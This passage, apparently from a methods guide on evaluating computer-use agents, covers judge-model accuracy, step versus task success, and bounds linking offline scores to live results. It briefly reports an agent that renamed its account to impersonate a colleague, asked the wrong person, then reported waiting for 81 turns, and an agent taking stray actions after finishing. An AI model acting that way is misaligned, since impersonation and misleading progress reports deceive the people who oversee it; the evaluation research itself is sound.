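Practice and direct testing also help. *PSPA-BENCH* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a test of phone agents that follow users' personal preferences, had annotators practise on 20 trial recordings. *Beyond Binary* (Sun, Fu and colleagues, 2026) settled unclear cases by carrying out the action in a phone emulator. This is especially useful when the agent's action differs from the demonstrator's, since the recording does not show what the agent's action would do.

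The evaluator should measure agreement between the two people before looking at the judge's scores. If they often disagree about location, the instructions may be unclear on some point, such as whether clicking the label beside a checkbox counts. The evaluator should clarify the instructions and have both people label the steps again. A third person can settle the remaining disagreements, but the evaluator should calculate agreement from the labels made before any discussion.

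Measuring the judge's accuracy on each field separately can also miss cases where its score for one field depends on another. In *Foundations of Proactive Agents*, Oh, Do and colleagues (2026) asked judge models to score how far users would trust an assistant that acts without being asked. The scores mostly followed how well the assistant had done the work, and changed little when it went further than the user wanted. In a separate study with 30 people, trust fell sharply after the assistant overstepped once, even when the work was correct. A judge of computer actions might similarly mark a correct button wrong because the click was in the wrong location. To test for this, the evaluator can take the steps where people accept the button but reject the location, and count how often the judge rejects both.

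### Intervals that resample whole tasks

Steps from the same task are not independent evidence. If the judge misreads one application's toolbar, it may make the same mistake at every step in that application. A common approximation for the effective number of steps is

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where *n* is the number of steps, *m* is the number of steps per task, and *ρ* is the correlation between the judge's errors within a task. With 300 steps from 30 tasks and a correlation of 0.2, the sample is worth about 107 independent steps.

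Resampling whole tasks accounts for this without an estimate of *ρ*. The evaluator draws 30 tasks at random from the original 30, allowing repeats, and recalculates the judge's specificity or kappa from all the labelled steps in the drawn tasks. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results gives the interval.

Wu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Multimodal LLMs on Code Generation for Complex Interactive Webpages*, use this kind of resampling for task scores. They had models write webpages, then had an agent try them out. The test has 871 reference actions but only 103 webpages, and the intervals are wide. GPT-5's success rate with the basic prompt was 31.1%, with an interval from 22.3% to 39.8%. That interval extends almost 9 points either side, although they write that such intervals typically extend no more than 5.

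### Which questions a judge answers well

OSWorld-Pro, published in September 2026, shows how much one judge's performance can vary across questions about the same step. It has 305 desktop tasks divided into 2,814 subgoals, such as adding a chart to a spreadsheet. It includes 67,264 human labels, four for each of about 16,800 steps.

A language model proposed the subgoals and people corrected them. Annotators then worked through recorded attempts by agents, with each action drawn on its screenshot. For each step, they noted which subgoal the agent was pursuing, whether that subgoal was feasible on that machine, whether the step made progress towards it, and whether the step completed it. A task went back for more work if the reviewer disagreed with the annotator on more than 5% of steps. The labelling took 25 people more than 5,000 hours.

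The judge, GPT-5.6-Sol, received every screenshot, action and piece of agent reasoning from an attempt in a single request. The table gives its macro-F1 at the highest reasoning setting, on a scale of 0 to 100. The human figures come from the reviewers' independent labels.

| Question | Judge | Human | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal does the step target? | 97.0 | 98.4 | 1.4 |
| Does the step complete the subgoal? | 94.3 | 97.6 | 3.3 |
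| Does the step make progress? | 74.7 | 94.1 | 19.4 |
| Is the subgoal feasible? | 61.9 | 91.6 | 29.7 |

The paper counts a judge's answer on feasibility only if the judge identified the right subgoal, its answer on progress only if it was right about feasibility, and its answer on completion only if it was right about progress. The 94.3 for completion therefore leaves out many of the steps that were hard for the judge to score.

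Wang and colleagues suspect that feasibility and progress are harder to judge because they are more subjective. A menu option may seem not to exist until someone opens the right submenu. A step that adds a feature to a program but also introduces a bug could reasonably count as progress or not. People also agree less on these two questions, but people still score above 90, so subjectivity explains only part of the gap.

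Missing instructions may explain some of the rest. Under the annotators' guidelines, checking finished work again does not count as progress, and a step unrelated to any subgoal counts as infeasible by default. The printed judge prompt includes neither rule and only has the judge decide whether the subgoal is feasible, progressed towards and completed. An evaluator should give the judge the same definitions as the annotators before concluding that it cannot answer the question.

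More reasoning made the judge worse at recognising infeasible subgoals. People labelled the subgoal infeasible at 15.3% of steps. GPT-5.6-Sol did so at 9.7% with reasoning turned off and 5.1% on the highest setting, and its feasibility score fell from 67.5 to 61.9. This may be because a model that reasons for longer finds more ways the subgoal might still be achieved.

The judge labeled 5.1% of cases infeasible, so it could have found at most a third of the infeasible cases. Even if all of those labels were correct, its macro-F1 could not have exceeded about 72, though its accuracy could have reached about 90%.

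The same change in reasoning raised the completion score from 67.8 to 94.3, so the best setting depends on whether the judge is scoring completion or progress. The best model for the money also depends on this, since GPT-5.6-Luna scored 93.3 on completion at its highest setting for about a sixteenth of the cost, but only 52.8 on progress.

The judge's agreement with people supports the benchmark's main score better than its breakdown by action type. The main score depends on which subgoals an agent completed, and the judge matched the human labels on 94.1% of subgoals, compared with 95.6% for the reviewers. The breakdown depends on the progress labels, where the judge is much weaker. It shows 86.5% of Claude Opus 5's steps making progress, compared with 85.5% of Claude Sonnet 5's, a difference too small to mean much.

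None of the four questions is about a single part of an action. A step could fail to make progress because the agent chose the wrong button, missed the click or mistyped a word. The progress question is the closest of the four to checking whether an action is valid, so the judge's high scores on subgoals and completion are weak evidence that it can grade individual actions.

### Completed instructions on a phone

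Nie and colleagues' judge also tracks progress through a task. It receives the screenshots from an agent's attempt and a checklist of small instructions, such as opening the search page or setting a price filter, and marks each instruction as completed or not. Three annotators marked the same checklists for 100 attempts, and their majority vote decided each label.

The judge agreed with the majority on 93% of instructions, with a kappa of 0.86. It found 95% of the completed instructions, and 92% of the instructions it marked as completed had been completed. These figures imply a specificity of about 0.91. Accuracy was slightly lower on instructions that depended on the user's preferences (91%) than on those that were the same for everyone (94%).

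The researchers also sorted the errors by cause:

| Cause of disagreement | Share of errors | Share of all labels |
|---|---|---|
| The agent had partly completed the instruction | 42% | 2.9% |
| The agent took a valid route missing from the checklist | 31% | 2.2% |
| The screen changed between screenshots | 27% | 1.9% |

Better definitions would help the judge score partial completion, and a fuller checklist would help it recognize valid routes. But no change to the prompt can let the judge see what happened between two screenshots.

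The annotators' agreement with one another had a kappa of 0.87, almost the same as the judge's 0.86. The two figures are not quite comparable because the judge was compared with the majority of three annotators, which should be more reliable than any one annotator and so somewhat easier to agree with.

This study comes closer than OSWorld-Pro to scoring individual actions, because some of its checklist items take only one or two taps. But its judge receives the screens that followed each action, unlike a judge in an offline test.

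### When two judges agree

Some papers report agreement between judge models as evidence that the scores are reliable. Wu and colleagues use a language model to match each action in a reference sequence with a step the agent took on the generated webpage. They repeated the matching on 68 webpages with three other models. On average, two models made the same decision on 90.4% of reference actions, either matching the action to the same step or both leaving it unmatched.

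This shows that the choice of model makes a limited difference, but not that the matches are right. Two judges that wrongly accept the same 20 steps out of 100 agree perfectly with each other but only 80% of the time with people. Models with similar training may well share such mistakes.

Disagreement between judges is more informative than agreement, because when two judges give different answers to a question with one right answer, at least one must be wrong. Pairs of the four models disagreed on 9.6% of decisions on average, so the models' average error rate must be at least 4.8%, but this comparison can't set an upper limit on it.

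According to the paper's appendix, the reported kappa of 0.853 with people comes from two developers who checked whether the agent's actions had been extracted correctly from its logs. The figure therefore doesn't measure how well the matching model works, though the main text also cites it as evidence for that model.

The average share of completed actions ranged from 61.9% to 66.1% depending on the matching model. Wu and colleagues say this range is well below the gaps between the models they tested, but some gaps are smaller. With the basic prompt, InternVL3.5 completed 50.7% of actions and Grok-4 completed 48.7%, a difference of only 2 points. Comparing two models is safer when the same matching model scores both, although it may still suit one model's pages better than the other's.

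### Ranking actions and accepting them

A judge can rank agents or actions correctly and still give them the wrong scores. If it overstates every agent's step success rate by 15 points, its scores still correlate perfectly with people's.

Nie and colleagues report both kinds of agreement for 25 tasks. The share of instructions that their judge marked as completed had a correlation of 0.95 with human ratings and a mean squared error of 0.005, which is a typical error of about 7 percentage points after taking the square root. A score based on a single reference path had a correlation of 0.47 and a typical error of about 25 points. They report that almost all of the judge's scores fell within 5 points of the human ratings, so a few tasks must have had much larger errors to bring the typical error up to 7.

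Sun and colleagues test only ranking. Their benchmark, BBBench, tests critics, judge models that compare possible actions so the agent can take the best one. It contains 18,192 candidate actions on 591 phone screens, or about 31 per screen. Three annotators first decided whether each action would advance the task. They then labeled each useful action as best or roundabout, and each useless one as plausible but wrong or unrelated. If the user wants to buy a sweater, "Buy now" is best, "Add to cart" is roundabout, opening the cart is plausible but wrong, and "Back" is unrelated.

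The test measures how often a critic gives the higher score to the better of two actions. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Pair of actions | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | BBCritic-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best and roundabout | 77.4% | 80.7% | 78.7% |
| Roundabout and plausible but wrong | 59.8% | 62.5% | 52.7% |
| Plausible but wrong and unrelated | 75.0% | 71.4% | 74.1% |

All three critics are weakest at telling a valid but roundabout action from a plausible mistake. BBCritic-7B, which the researchers trained for this kind of ranking, does little better than chance. A judge used to credit valid actions that differ from the reference must make the same distinction, so it may be unreliable there. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro have since had several successors, so current models may do better.

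Some of the difficulty may come from the labels. In one example, the task is to subscribe to a YouTube channel, and the "Subscribe" button is already visible. The annotators labelled clicking the channel's picture as roundabout but useful, but a critic could reasonably call it useless. Sun and colleagues don't report how often the annotators agreed, so it isn't clear how close to 100% a person would score.

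The same screen shows that a critic that ranks actions well may not accept the right ones, and vice versa. The paper prints scores for 11 of the 36 candidate actions. BBCritic puts all 11 in the right order, but the lowest useful action scores 7.47 and the highest useless one 7.38. A pass mark of 7 would accept two useless actions, and a pass mark of 8 would reject two useful ones. GAIA, a critic trained to give yes-or-no verdicts, gets nine of the 11 right by accepting only the two clicks on "Subscribe", but the score behind its verdicts is higher for opening an unnamed app than for subscribing.

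OS-Critic Bench, part of the OS-Oracle project, is closer to step scoring. Sun and colleagues count 738 samples in it, each with a single action labelled right or wrong. This yes-or-no test is more relevant than a ranking to an evaluator marking a recorded step, who has only one action to accept or reject. Sun and colleagues criticise the format because it cannot test whether a critic ranks many actions correctly.

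### The missing test of individual fields

None of these five studies checks a judge's separate marks for an action's button, location and text against a person's. OSWorld-Pro and PSPA-Bench measure progress through a task, the webpage study measures agreement between models, and BBBench and OS-Critic Bench assess whole actions. MobileJudgeBench and AgentRewardBench are even further from such a check, since they test verdicts on whole attempts.

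Suitable human labels exist for one agent, whose *CUA-Suite* steps Nayak and colleagues checked by hand without a judge model. Running a judge on those steps would show how well it assesses location, but not how well it assesses the button or the text, because the annotators marked the action type and arguments together. An evaluator needs new labels for those fields and for any other agent.

### Correcting the score for the judge's errors

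Once the evaluator knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity, a short formula can correct a step success rate. The judge accepts some valid steps and some invalid ones, so the rate it reports is

$$\text{judged rate} = \text{sensitivity} \times \text{true rate} + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \text{true rate})$$

Solving for the true rate gives

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{judged rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

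The judge in the sampling example has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.70. Suppose it accepts 80% of agent A's steps and 55% of agent B's.

| | Judged rate | Calculation | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.80 | (0.80 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.65 | 0.77 |
| Agent B | 0.55 | (0.55 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.65 | 0.38 |

Agent B loses more because it makes more mistakes, and the judge passes 30% of them. The gap between the agents grows from 25 to 38 points.

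The correction also makes any error in the judged rate about 1.5 times as large, because it divides by 0.65. The specificity is an estimate too, based in the sampling example on 17 false passes among 200 checked steps. Chance variation in that number alone would put agent B's corrected rate anywhere from about 30% to 47%. The range would be wider if the false passes came from only a few tasks. Checking more of the steps that the judge accepted would narrow it.

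The formula can produce impossible answers. With these error rates, a judged rate below 0.30 gives a negative estimate of the true rate. A small negative estimate may be due to chance, but a large one means the judge's error rates on the new steps differ from those in the sample.

Using one pair of error rates for both agents assumes that the judge is equally good at marking each of them. If its sensitivity is 0.95 for agent B too but its specificity differs, the same judged rate of 0.55 can mean very different things:

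| Specificity for agent B | Corrected rate for agent B |
|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.20 |
| 0.70 | 0.38 |
| 0.85 | 0.50 |

The judge might mark one agent less accurately than another for several reasons. If it reads the agents' reasoning, it may miss more mistakes by an agent that writes confidently. One agent may also make more of the plausible mistakes that critics in BBBench struggled to recognise. And a judge may favour models related to it. Wang and colleagues say they are less worried about this because GPT-5.6-Sol, as judge, scored four other models above itself, but it could have inflated its own score and still ranked fifth.

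A judge can rank two agents in the wrong order if its error rates differ between them. Suppose it accepts 80% of the first agent's steps and 76% of the second's, with a sensitivity of 0.95 for both. If its specificity is 0.50 for the first agent and 0.90 for the second, their true rates of correct steps are 67% and 78%. Correcting both scores with a shared specificity of 0.70 gives 77% and 71%, which still ranks the first agent higher. A shared correction cannot change the order of two agents because it applies the same upward-sloping line to both scores.

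An evaluator who needs to know which of two agents is better should therefore have people label a sample of steps from each. The labels give each agent's step success rate directly, as they gave 77% in the sampling example, so the formula is unnecessary. The formula is more useful for later versions of an agent whose steps nobody has labelled, as long as the evaluator occasionally checks a small new sample to see whether the judge's error rates have changed.

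## Why a high step score need not mean finished tasks

Suppose a task takes *N* steps, every step must be right, and the agent gets each one right with probability *p*. If errors are independent, it finishes the task with probability *p*ᴺ.

| Steps right | 6-step tasks finished | 20-step tasks finished | 50-step tasks finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 53% | 12% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 74% | 36% | 8% |
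| 99% | 94% | 82% | 61% |

To finish 80% of 20-step tasks, an agent would need to get 98.9% of steps right.

This arithmetic works well on short recordings. In *UItron*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested phone agents on 545 recorded steps from 109 tasks in Chinese apps, about five steps per task. The table compares *p*⁵ with the share of recordings on which each agent matched every step.

| Agent | Steps matched | Full matches predicted | Full matches found |
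|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-7B | 75.1% | 24% | 22.4% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 77.4% | 28% | 29.3% |
| UI-TARS-72B | 80.5% | 34% | 32.8% |
| UItron-7B | 82.7% | 39% | 40.5% |
| UItron-72B | 84.1% | 42% | 47.4% |

A gap of 9 points between the best and worst step scores becomes a gap of 25 points in full matches. (The percentages in the last column fit 116 tasks better than 109, which would raise each prediction by about two points.)

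Live tasks that run long are less predictable. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, calls the idea that errors compound independently from step to step "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". It finds that long runs tend either to go well or to go badly wrong.

### Hard steps, repairs and decisive steps

Errors usually cluster on hard steps, and the effect on task success depends on how those steps are distributed across tasks. An agent that gets 95% of steps right on 20-step tasks finishes 36% of them if errors are independent and equally likely at every step. With the same average, it finishes 30% if every task contains one step that it gets right half the time and it gets 97.4% of the others right. If half the tasks are easy (99% per step) and half are hard (91%), it finishes 48%.

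Agents can also undo some errors. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, had people mark the first mistake in 2,518 agent runs. The agents still solved the task in 30.5% of the runs that contained a mistake. They recovered 72% of the time in software engineering, where a failing test or an error message often exposes the problem, and 19% of the time in tasks done in a text terminal.

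In the 20-step example, the agent gets through 36% of tasks without a mistake. If it recovers in 19% of the rest, it finishes 48% of all tasks, and if it recovers in 72%, it finishes 82%. Neither recovery rate necessarily applies to an agent that clicks on a screen, where a wrong click only sometimes has an obvious effect.

Finally, some steps matter more than others. In the invoice task, a wrong email address ruins the result, while scrolling too far in a menu wastes only a moment. If 5 of the 20 steps decide the outcome, an agent that is 95% accurate on every step finishes 77% of tasks. An agent that is 80% accurate on those five steps and always right on the rest has the same 95% step score but finishes 33% of tasks.

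An evaluator could give decisive steps more weight, but these steps are hard to identify in advance. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used a model to trace the errors in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The original error typically occurred 18% of the way through the run, long before its effect was visible. Rahman and colleagues found no single turning point in about 43% of failed runs; in those runs, the failure built up gradually.

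### Valid actions that count as errors

Two features of offline scoring push the step score in opposite directions. One is that it marks some valid actions as wrong, which makes the agent look worse than it is. *Act2Intention* gives the example of an agent pressing the phone's Back button where the demonstrator tapped the back arrow inside the app.

*GUI-Libra* calls this problem partial verifiability. If the answer key is sound and the matching rule is strict, a match shows that the action is valid, but a mismatch doesn't show that it is invalid. The paper illustrates the consequence with two agents choosing among three actions. Applied to step 1 of the invoice task, its numbers look like this:

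| | Agent E | Agent F |
|---|---|---|
| Presses F2 (the reference action) | 20% | 40% |
| Right-clicks the file (also valid) | 70% | 10% |
| Does something that ruins the task | 10% | 50% |
| Offline score | 20% | 40% |
| Chance of a valid action | 90% | 50% |

Agent F has twice the offline score, although it is five times as likely to ruin the task. The offline score understates some agents more than others, so correcting every score by the same amount for valid alternatives would not fix the ranking. Training can cause the same reversal, because a developer who rewards an agent only for matching the recording may turn an agent like E into one like F and see its score improve.

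### Screens on which nothing has gone wrong

The other feature of an offline test makes the agent look better than it is. The test supplies the demonstrator's history at every step, so it measures how the agent behaves when everything so far has gone right.

Agents are much more likely to make a mistake right after making another. In the terminal tasks that Rahman and colleagues studied, the agent's next step was wrong 5.3% of the time after a correct step and 58.1% of the time after a wrong one. An offline test would only score steps that follow correct ones, so it might report a step score of about 95%. In live 20-step runs with these error rates, the agent would get about 89% of steps right and complete 34% of runs without a mistake. The effect of a mistake is probably smaller than these error rates suggest, because some tasks are hard throughout and would produce consecutive errors anyway.

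A mistake can also spoil the task without causing more wrong steps. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes how a wrong ID or a missing filter stays in an agent's working state, and later steps build on it as if it were correct. In the invoice task, an agent that types "invoice_marhc" at step 2 can do the remaining four steps correctly and still send Dana a misnamed file. In 84.1% of the failed software and terminal runs that Rahman and colleagues examined, the last step looked correct on its own.

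*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes an extreme case. An agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then spent 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Waiting is reasonable after asking the right person, so a judge that relied on the agent's version of events could accept each of those turns. The run had 98 actions in all, so its step score would then be about 83% or more.

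Sager and colleagues call step success rate a conservative estimate of how often an agent's steps are correct. That is true on recorded screens if the matching rule is strict, but it may not be true on screens the agent reaches by itself.

### The GUI-Libra theorem

*GUI-Libra* combines both effects in one inequality:

$$J \ge 1 - H \cdot C \cdot (1 - M - \eta)$$

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *J* | The probability that the agent completes the task when it acts by itself |
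| *H* | The maximum number of steps |
| *C* | The mismatch between the states the agent visits and the recorded states |
| *M* | The offline match rate: the probability that the agent takes the reference action, averaged over recorded states |
| *η* | The probability that it takes a valid action other than the reference, averaged over the same states |

A state here includes the instruction, the screen and the history. The mismatch is the largest ratio between how often the agent is in a state and how often that state occurs in the recordings:

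$$C = \max_{t}\ \sup_{s}\ \frac{d_{t}(s)}{d_{\text{recorded}}(s)}$$

where *d*ₜ(*s*) is the probability that the agent is in state *s* at step *t*. If the agent reaches some dialog box at step 4 in 6% of its attempts, and that box makes up 2% of the recorded steps, *C* is at least 3.

The paper's proof assumes that every failed attempt contains at least one invalid action, so the probability of failure is at most the probability of at least one invalid action. By the union bound, that probability is at most the sum of the probabilities of an invalid action at each step, whether or not errors are independent.

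The probability of an invalid action at step *t* is an average over the states the agent visits. The agent visits no state more than *C* times as often as that state occurs in the recordings, so this average is at most *C* times the average over recorded states.

On recorded states, the agent takes the reference action with probability *M* and another valid action with probability *η*, so it takes an invalid action with probability 1 − *M* − *η*. Multiplying this by *C* and summing over *H* steps gives the largest possible probability of failure. Subtracting that from 1 gives the smallest possible probability of success, which is the theorem's result.

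Here are some results for ten-step tasks with a match rate of 0.90:

| *C* | *η* | Calculation | Task success is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 1 − 10 × 1 × 0.02 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 1 − 10 × 2 × 0.02 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 1 − 10 × 5 × 0.02 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 − 10 × 1 × 0.10 | 0 |

The first and last rows have the same offline score, but four-fifths of the mismatches in the first row are valid actions, compared with none in the last. If errors were independent, the agent in the last row would finish 35% of its tasks. The bound is zero because it allows for the worst case, in which every run contains exactly one error.

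### What the theorem assumes

The theorem assumes that an attempt fails only if the agent takes an invalid action. In practice, an attempt can also fail because the app crashes, a login expires, or the agent runs out of steps on a valid but slow route. The theorem also assumes that every reference action is valid, but some of AndroidControl's original labels are invalid.

A more restrictive condition is that the agent visits only states that occur in the recordings. Otherwise the ratio in *C* has a zero in its denominator. An agent that left-clicks the file at step 3 reaches a screen that the demonstrator never saw. So does an agent that right-clicks at step 1, even though that action is valid. With one recording per task, the condition allows alternative actions that lead to the same screen, such as the two ways of going back on a phone, but not routes through other screens.

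*C* is at least 1, because the agent can't visit every state less often than the recordings contain it. Taken literally, the definition makes *C* at least 10 for ten-step recordings if the state includes the history. The agent is then always in a third-step state at step 3, but such states make up only a tenth of the recorded data. With *C* = 10, the first row of the table becomes 1 − 10 × 10 × 0.02, or −1.

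If all the recordings have *H* steps, comparing each of the agent's steps only with recorded steps at the same position, such as third steps with third steps, removes the extra factor. The rest of the proof still holds, and *C* can then be 1, as in the table.

### The bound at real match rates

The bound is above zero only if the agent takes invalid actions on less than 1/(*H* × *C*) of recorded steps. For 20-step tasks, that means less than 5% even when *C* is 1.

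*GUI-Libra*'s own agents are far from this. GUI-Libra-8B matches 64.3% of the steps in AndroidControl-v2 when it receives only the overall goal. In AndroidWorld, the live phone test, it may take up to 20 steps per task. With *C* at 1 and *η* at 0, the bound is 1 − 20 × 0.357, or about −6, which is uninformative because a probability can't be negative. The bound is negative even for a three-step task. For it to be above zero at 20 steps, more than 86% of the agent's mismatches would have to be valid actions. The agent completed 42.6% of AndroidWorld tasks.

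The lower bound is somewhat higher for very short tasks with high match rates. UItron-72B matches 84.1% of steps on tasks of about five steps, which gives a bound of about 0.20 if *C* is 1. If *C* is above 1.26, that bound also falls below zero.

An offline test measures neither *η* nor *C*. People or a judge model could estimate *η* by marking the mismatches, but *C* depends on where the agent goes when it acts on its own. The paper derives a limit on *C* for an agent that training keeps close to an earlier version of itself, but this limit grows in proportion to the rarity of the rarest recorded state. If 40,000 recorded steps are all different states, allowing the agent's behaviour to change by a KL divergence of only 0.0001 per state raises the limit on *C* by more than 5,000 over ten steps.

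*GUI-Libra* says that the match rate becomes predictive of task success if *C* stays bounded and *η* is small or stable. The theorem itself shows only that a higher match rate raises the minimum possible success rate. Actual success can lie anywhere above that minimum and could fall while the minimum rises. The theorem therefore explains why step scores and task success can diverge, but whether one predicts the other in practice has to be measured, for example with the correlations that the paper reports between versions of its agents.

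### Whether a full match guarantees success

Full matches are said to give a lower bound on true task success. The argument is that a live attempt starts on the same screen as the recording, so the agent takes the same first action, reaches the second recorded screen, and continues this way to the goal. Successes by other routes can only raise the live figure.

Two comparisons fit this claim. Sager and colleagues cite an agent whose success rate rose from 12% offline to 36% live. In tests by Zeng and colleagues, UI-TARS-1.5-7B fully matched 29.3% of recordings but completed 38.9% of live tasks. They attribute the difference to the agent being able to recover from errors live. But the live test kept only 86 tasks, and GPT-4o judged the results, so easier tasks or a lenient judge could explain some of the rise. UItron's scores also rose, but its live results come from a version that had additional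 training.

The argument fails if the matching rule accepts actions that would not work. Suppose each task takes five clicks, and a loose distance rule accepts 95% of the agent's clicks, though a tenth of those accepted miss their target. If errors are independent, the agent fully matches 77% of recordings (0.95⁵). But only 85.5% of its clicks are both accepted and effective, so it would complete 46% of tasks with those clicks (0.855⁵). Even if every rejected click would have worked, it would complete only 61% (0.905⁵). Unless the agent recovers from many of its errors, its true success rate is below the 77% that was supposed to be a lower bound.

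Crediting more routes makes the lower bound less reliable. When a test uses a single recording, the valid routes it rejects offset some of the false passes. *ElderBench* merges several routes into its task graphs, which brings its score closer to the truth but leaves fewer wrong rejections to offset false passes. It also accepts clicks within 50 pixels of the reference and approximate text matches. A fuzzy text rule could pass a phone number with one wrong digit, even though the call would go to the wrong person.

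A test can also miss failures in the steps it leaves out. Qu and colleagues report some scores that exclude actions the agent cannot produce. If a whole-task score skips those steps, an agent can pass on a recorded task that it could not have carried out. A recording without a final "finished" action doesn't test whether the agent stops once the task is done. In OSWorld-Pro, Wang and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 sometimes completed every subgoal and then kept taking irrelevant actions, occasionally for more than 50 steps. An agent that did this after emailing the invoice might send it twice or move the file.

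The share of recordings an agent fully matches is a lower bound on its task success rate, apart from chance variation, if the answer key is right, the rule accepts only actions with the same effect as the reference, the test covers the decision to stop, and the live software responds as it did in the recording. An evaluator can check most of this by replaying the agent's own accepted actions on a working machine. If the agent fully matches 100 of 300 recordings but only 80 of those replays reach the goal, the lower bound drops from 33% to 27%.

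## How well step scores have predicted task success

Researchers have tested some agents both on recordings and on working machines. In these tests, an agent with a much higher step success rate usually finishes more tasks, but an agent that leads by only a few points often does not.

### AgentNetBench and live desktop tasks

AgentNetBench provides the strongest case for an offline test. It accepts any of several actions as correct at each step. Wang and colleagues grouped their recordings by topic, chose 100 tasks near the centres of the groups, and removed redundant actions by hand. Of these tasks, 61 are on Windows and 39 on macOS. A click passes if it lands inside the target's box, a key combination must match exactly, and the agent must declare the task finished at the right step.

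They compared the agents' step success rates with their live results on OSWorld-Verified, where each agent had at most 15 steps per task. They report a clear positive correlation that follows a power law:

$$\text{task success} = A \times (\text{step success rate})^{k}$$

Their text does not state *A*, *k*, the number of models behind the curve or how well it fits. Five agents have both scores in their tables:

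| Agent | AgentNetBench, steps | OSWorld-Verified, tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 64.8% | 3.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 67.0% | 4.4% |
| OpenAI's computer-use agent | 73.1% | 26.0% |
| OpenCUA-7B | 75.2% | 24.3% |
| OpenCUA-32B | 79.1% | 29.7% |

A power law fitted to these five points has an exponent of about 13, and the logarithms of the two scores have a correlation of 0.95. Independent errors would also produce a power law, but with a multiplier *A* of 1 instead of the fitted value of about 8. The fitted curve passes 100% task success at a step success rate of about 85%, so it can't predict the task success of much better agents.

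The high correlation depends mostly on the gap between the two Qwen models, which finish fewer than 5% of tasks, and the other three agents, which finish at least 24%. Among those three, OpenCUA-7B scores 2.1 points higher than OpenAI's agent on steps but 1.7 points lower on task success. The difference in task success could be due to chance, since OpenCUA-7B's three runs ranged from 23.1% to 26.2%. With a limit of 100 steps, however, OpenAI's agent finishes 31.4% of tasks and OpenCUA-7B finishes 26.6%.

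One reason for the reversal may be that AgentNetBench favours the OpenCUA agents. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their agents score relatively high because the test resembles their training data in subject matter and types of action. Another reason may be that OpenAI's agent is better at deciding when to stop. It declared the task finished at the right step 80.0% of the time, compared with 44.3% for OpenCUA-7B. Only about 8% of the recorded steps test this decision, so it has little effect on the average score, but in a live task one stray click after the work is done can turn a success into a failure.

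Wang and colleagues expect the correlation to hold when agents are allowed few steps. AgentNetBench measures whether an agent's first choice is right, and an agent allowed more steps has more chances to correct a wrong choice.

A score that measures only how well an agent locates items on the screen can be a much worse guide to task success. On OSWorld-G, which tests this skill, Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored 46.5% and a smaller agent, OpenCUA-Qwen2-7B, scored 45.7%. In live tasks with a 15-step limit, Qwen2.5-VL-32B finished 3.0% and OpenCUA-Qwen2-7B finished 19.9%.

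### Evidence from phone tests

Researchers have long used action matching on the assumption that it tracks task completion. In 2023, Zhang and Zhang defended it by citing *Android in the Wild*, which they said had shown that action matching correlates with human estimates of completion. They gave no figure for the correlation, and an estimate of completion is weaker evidence than a check of the finished task.

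Qu and colleagues compared six models' step scores with their success on AndroidWorld, the live phone test. Scores from their semi-online method, which keeps some of the agent's own reasoning in the history, correlated more strongly with success than ordinary offline scores did. A live agent may also see its earlier reasoning, which could explain the difference.

Six models are too few to settle the question. A rank correlation across six models must reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The researchers also fitted three-parameter curves to the six points, which can make a relationship look tighter than it is. They present the semi-online score as an approximation, not a substitute for live testing.

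### Checkpoints from the same training run

Developers often use step scores to choose between checkpoints, the versions of a model saved during training. *GUI-Libra* tested this practice on agents with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters by comparing each checkpoint's step score on AndroidControl-v2 with its task success on AndroidWorld. Pearson correlation measures how closely the scores follow a straight line, and Spearman correlation compares only their rankings.

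| Checkpoints | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.76 | – |
| Trained with a penalty for drifting from the starting model | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Trained without the penalty | 0.63 | 0.53 |

The penalty compares the agent with a frozen copy of itself from the start of reinforcement learning. The more the agent's probabilities for its possible outputs differ from the copy's, the larger the penalty. This works against training the agent to always copy the demonstrator, for example by pressing F2 every time at step 1 of the invoice task.

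The training reward rose similarly with and without the penalty, but without it the agents' scores fell on both separate recordings and live tasks, and their outputs became less varied. Because the training reward is mostly a step score, a developer who watched only that reward would have seen steady improvement while the agent got worse. The developer could have found the problem without a live test by checking the scores on the separate recordings.

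The evidence that the penalty improves the correlation is less firm. The reported significance levels imply about 14 checkpoints in each group. The 95% interval is then about 0.68 to 0.96 for the correlation of 0.89, and about 0.15 to 0.87 for the correlation of 0.63. A standard test of the difference gives a *p*-value of about 0.11, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Checkpoints from the same run also resemble each other, so the real uncertainty is greater.

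The paper reports a different result for training that only teaches a model to find items on the screen, a task with one step and usually one right answer. Scores on two such tests had a correlation of about 0.98 even without the penalty, and neither fell sharply during training. This fits the explanation that multiple steps and multiple valid actions cause the problem, but both tests were offline, so the result doesn't show how well either would predict live success.

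### Choosing between versions of one agent

The paper's results for different versions of its 3-billion-parameter agent show how much a step score can miss. The recorded test has 398 steps and the live test has 115 tasks.

| Training | Recorded steps right | Live tasks finished |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, with written reasoning | 45.7% | 6 (5.2%) |
| The same, plus examples without reasoning | 45.5% | 13 (11.3%) |
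| The same, with extra weight on actions and coordinates | 44.5% | 15 (13.0%) |
| Reinforcement learning added, no penalty | 49.8% | 25 (21.7%) |
| Reinforcement learning added, small penalty | 55.8% | 29 (25.2%) |
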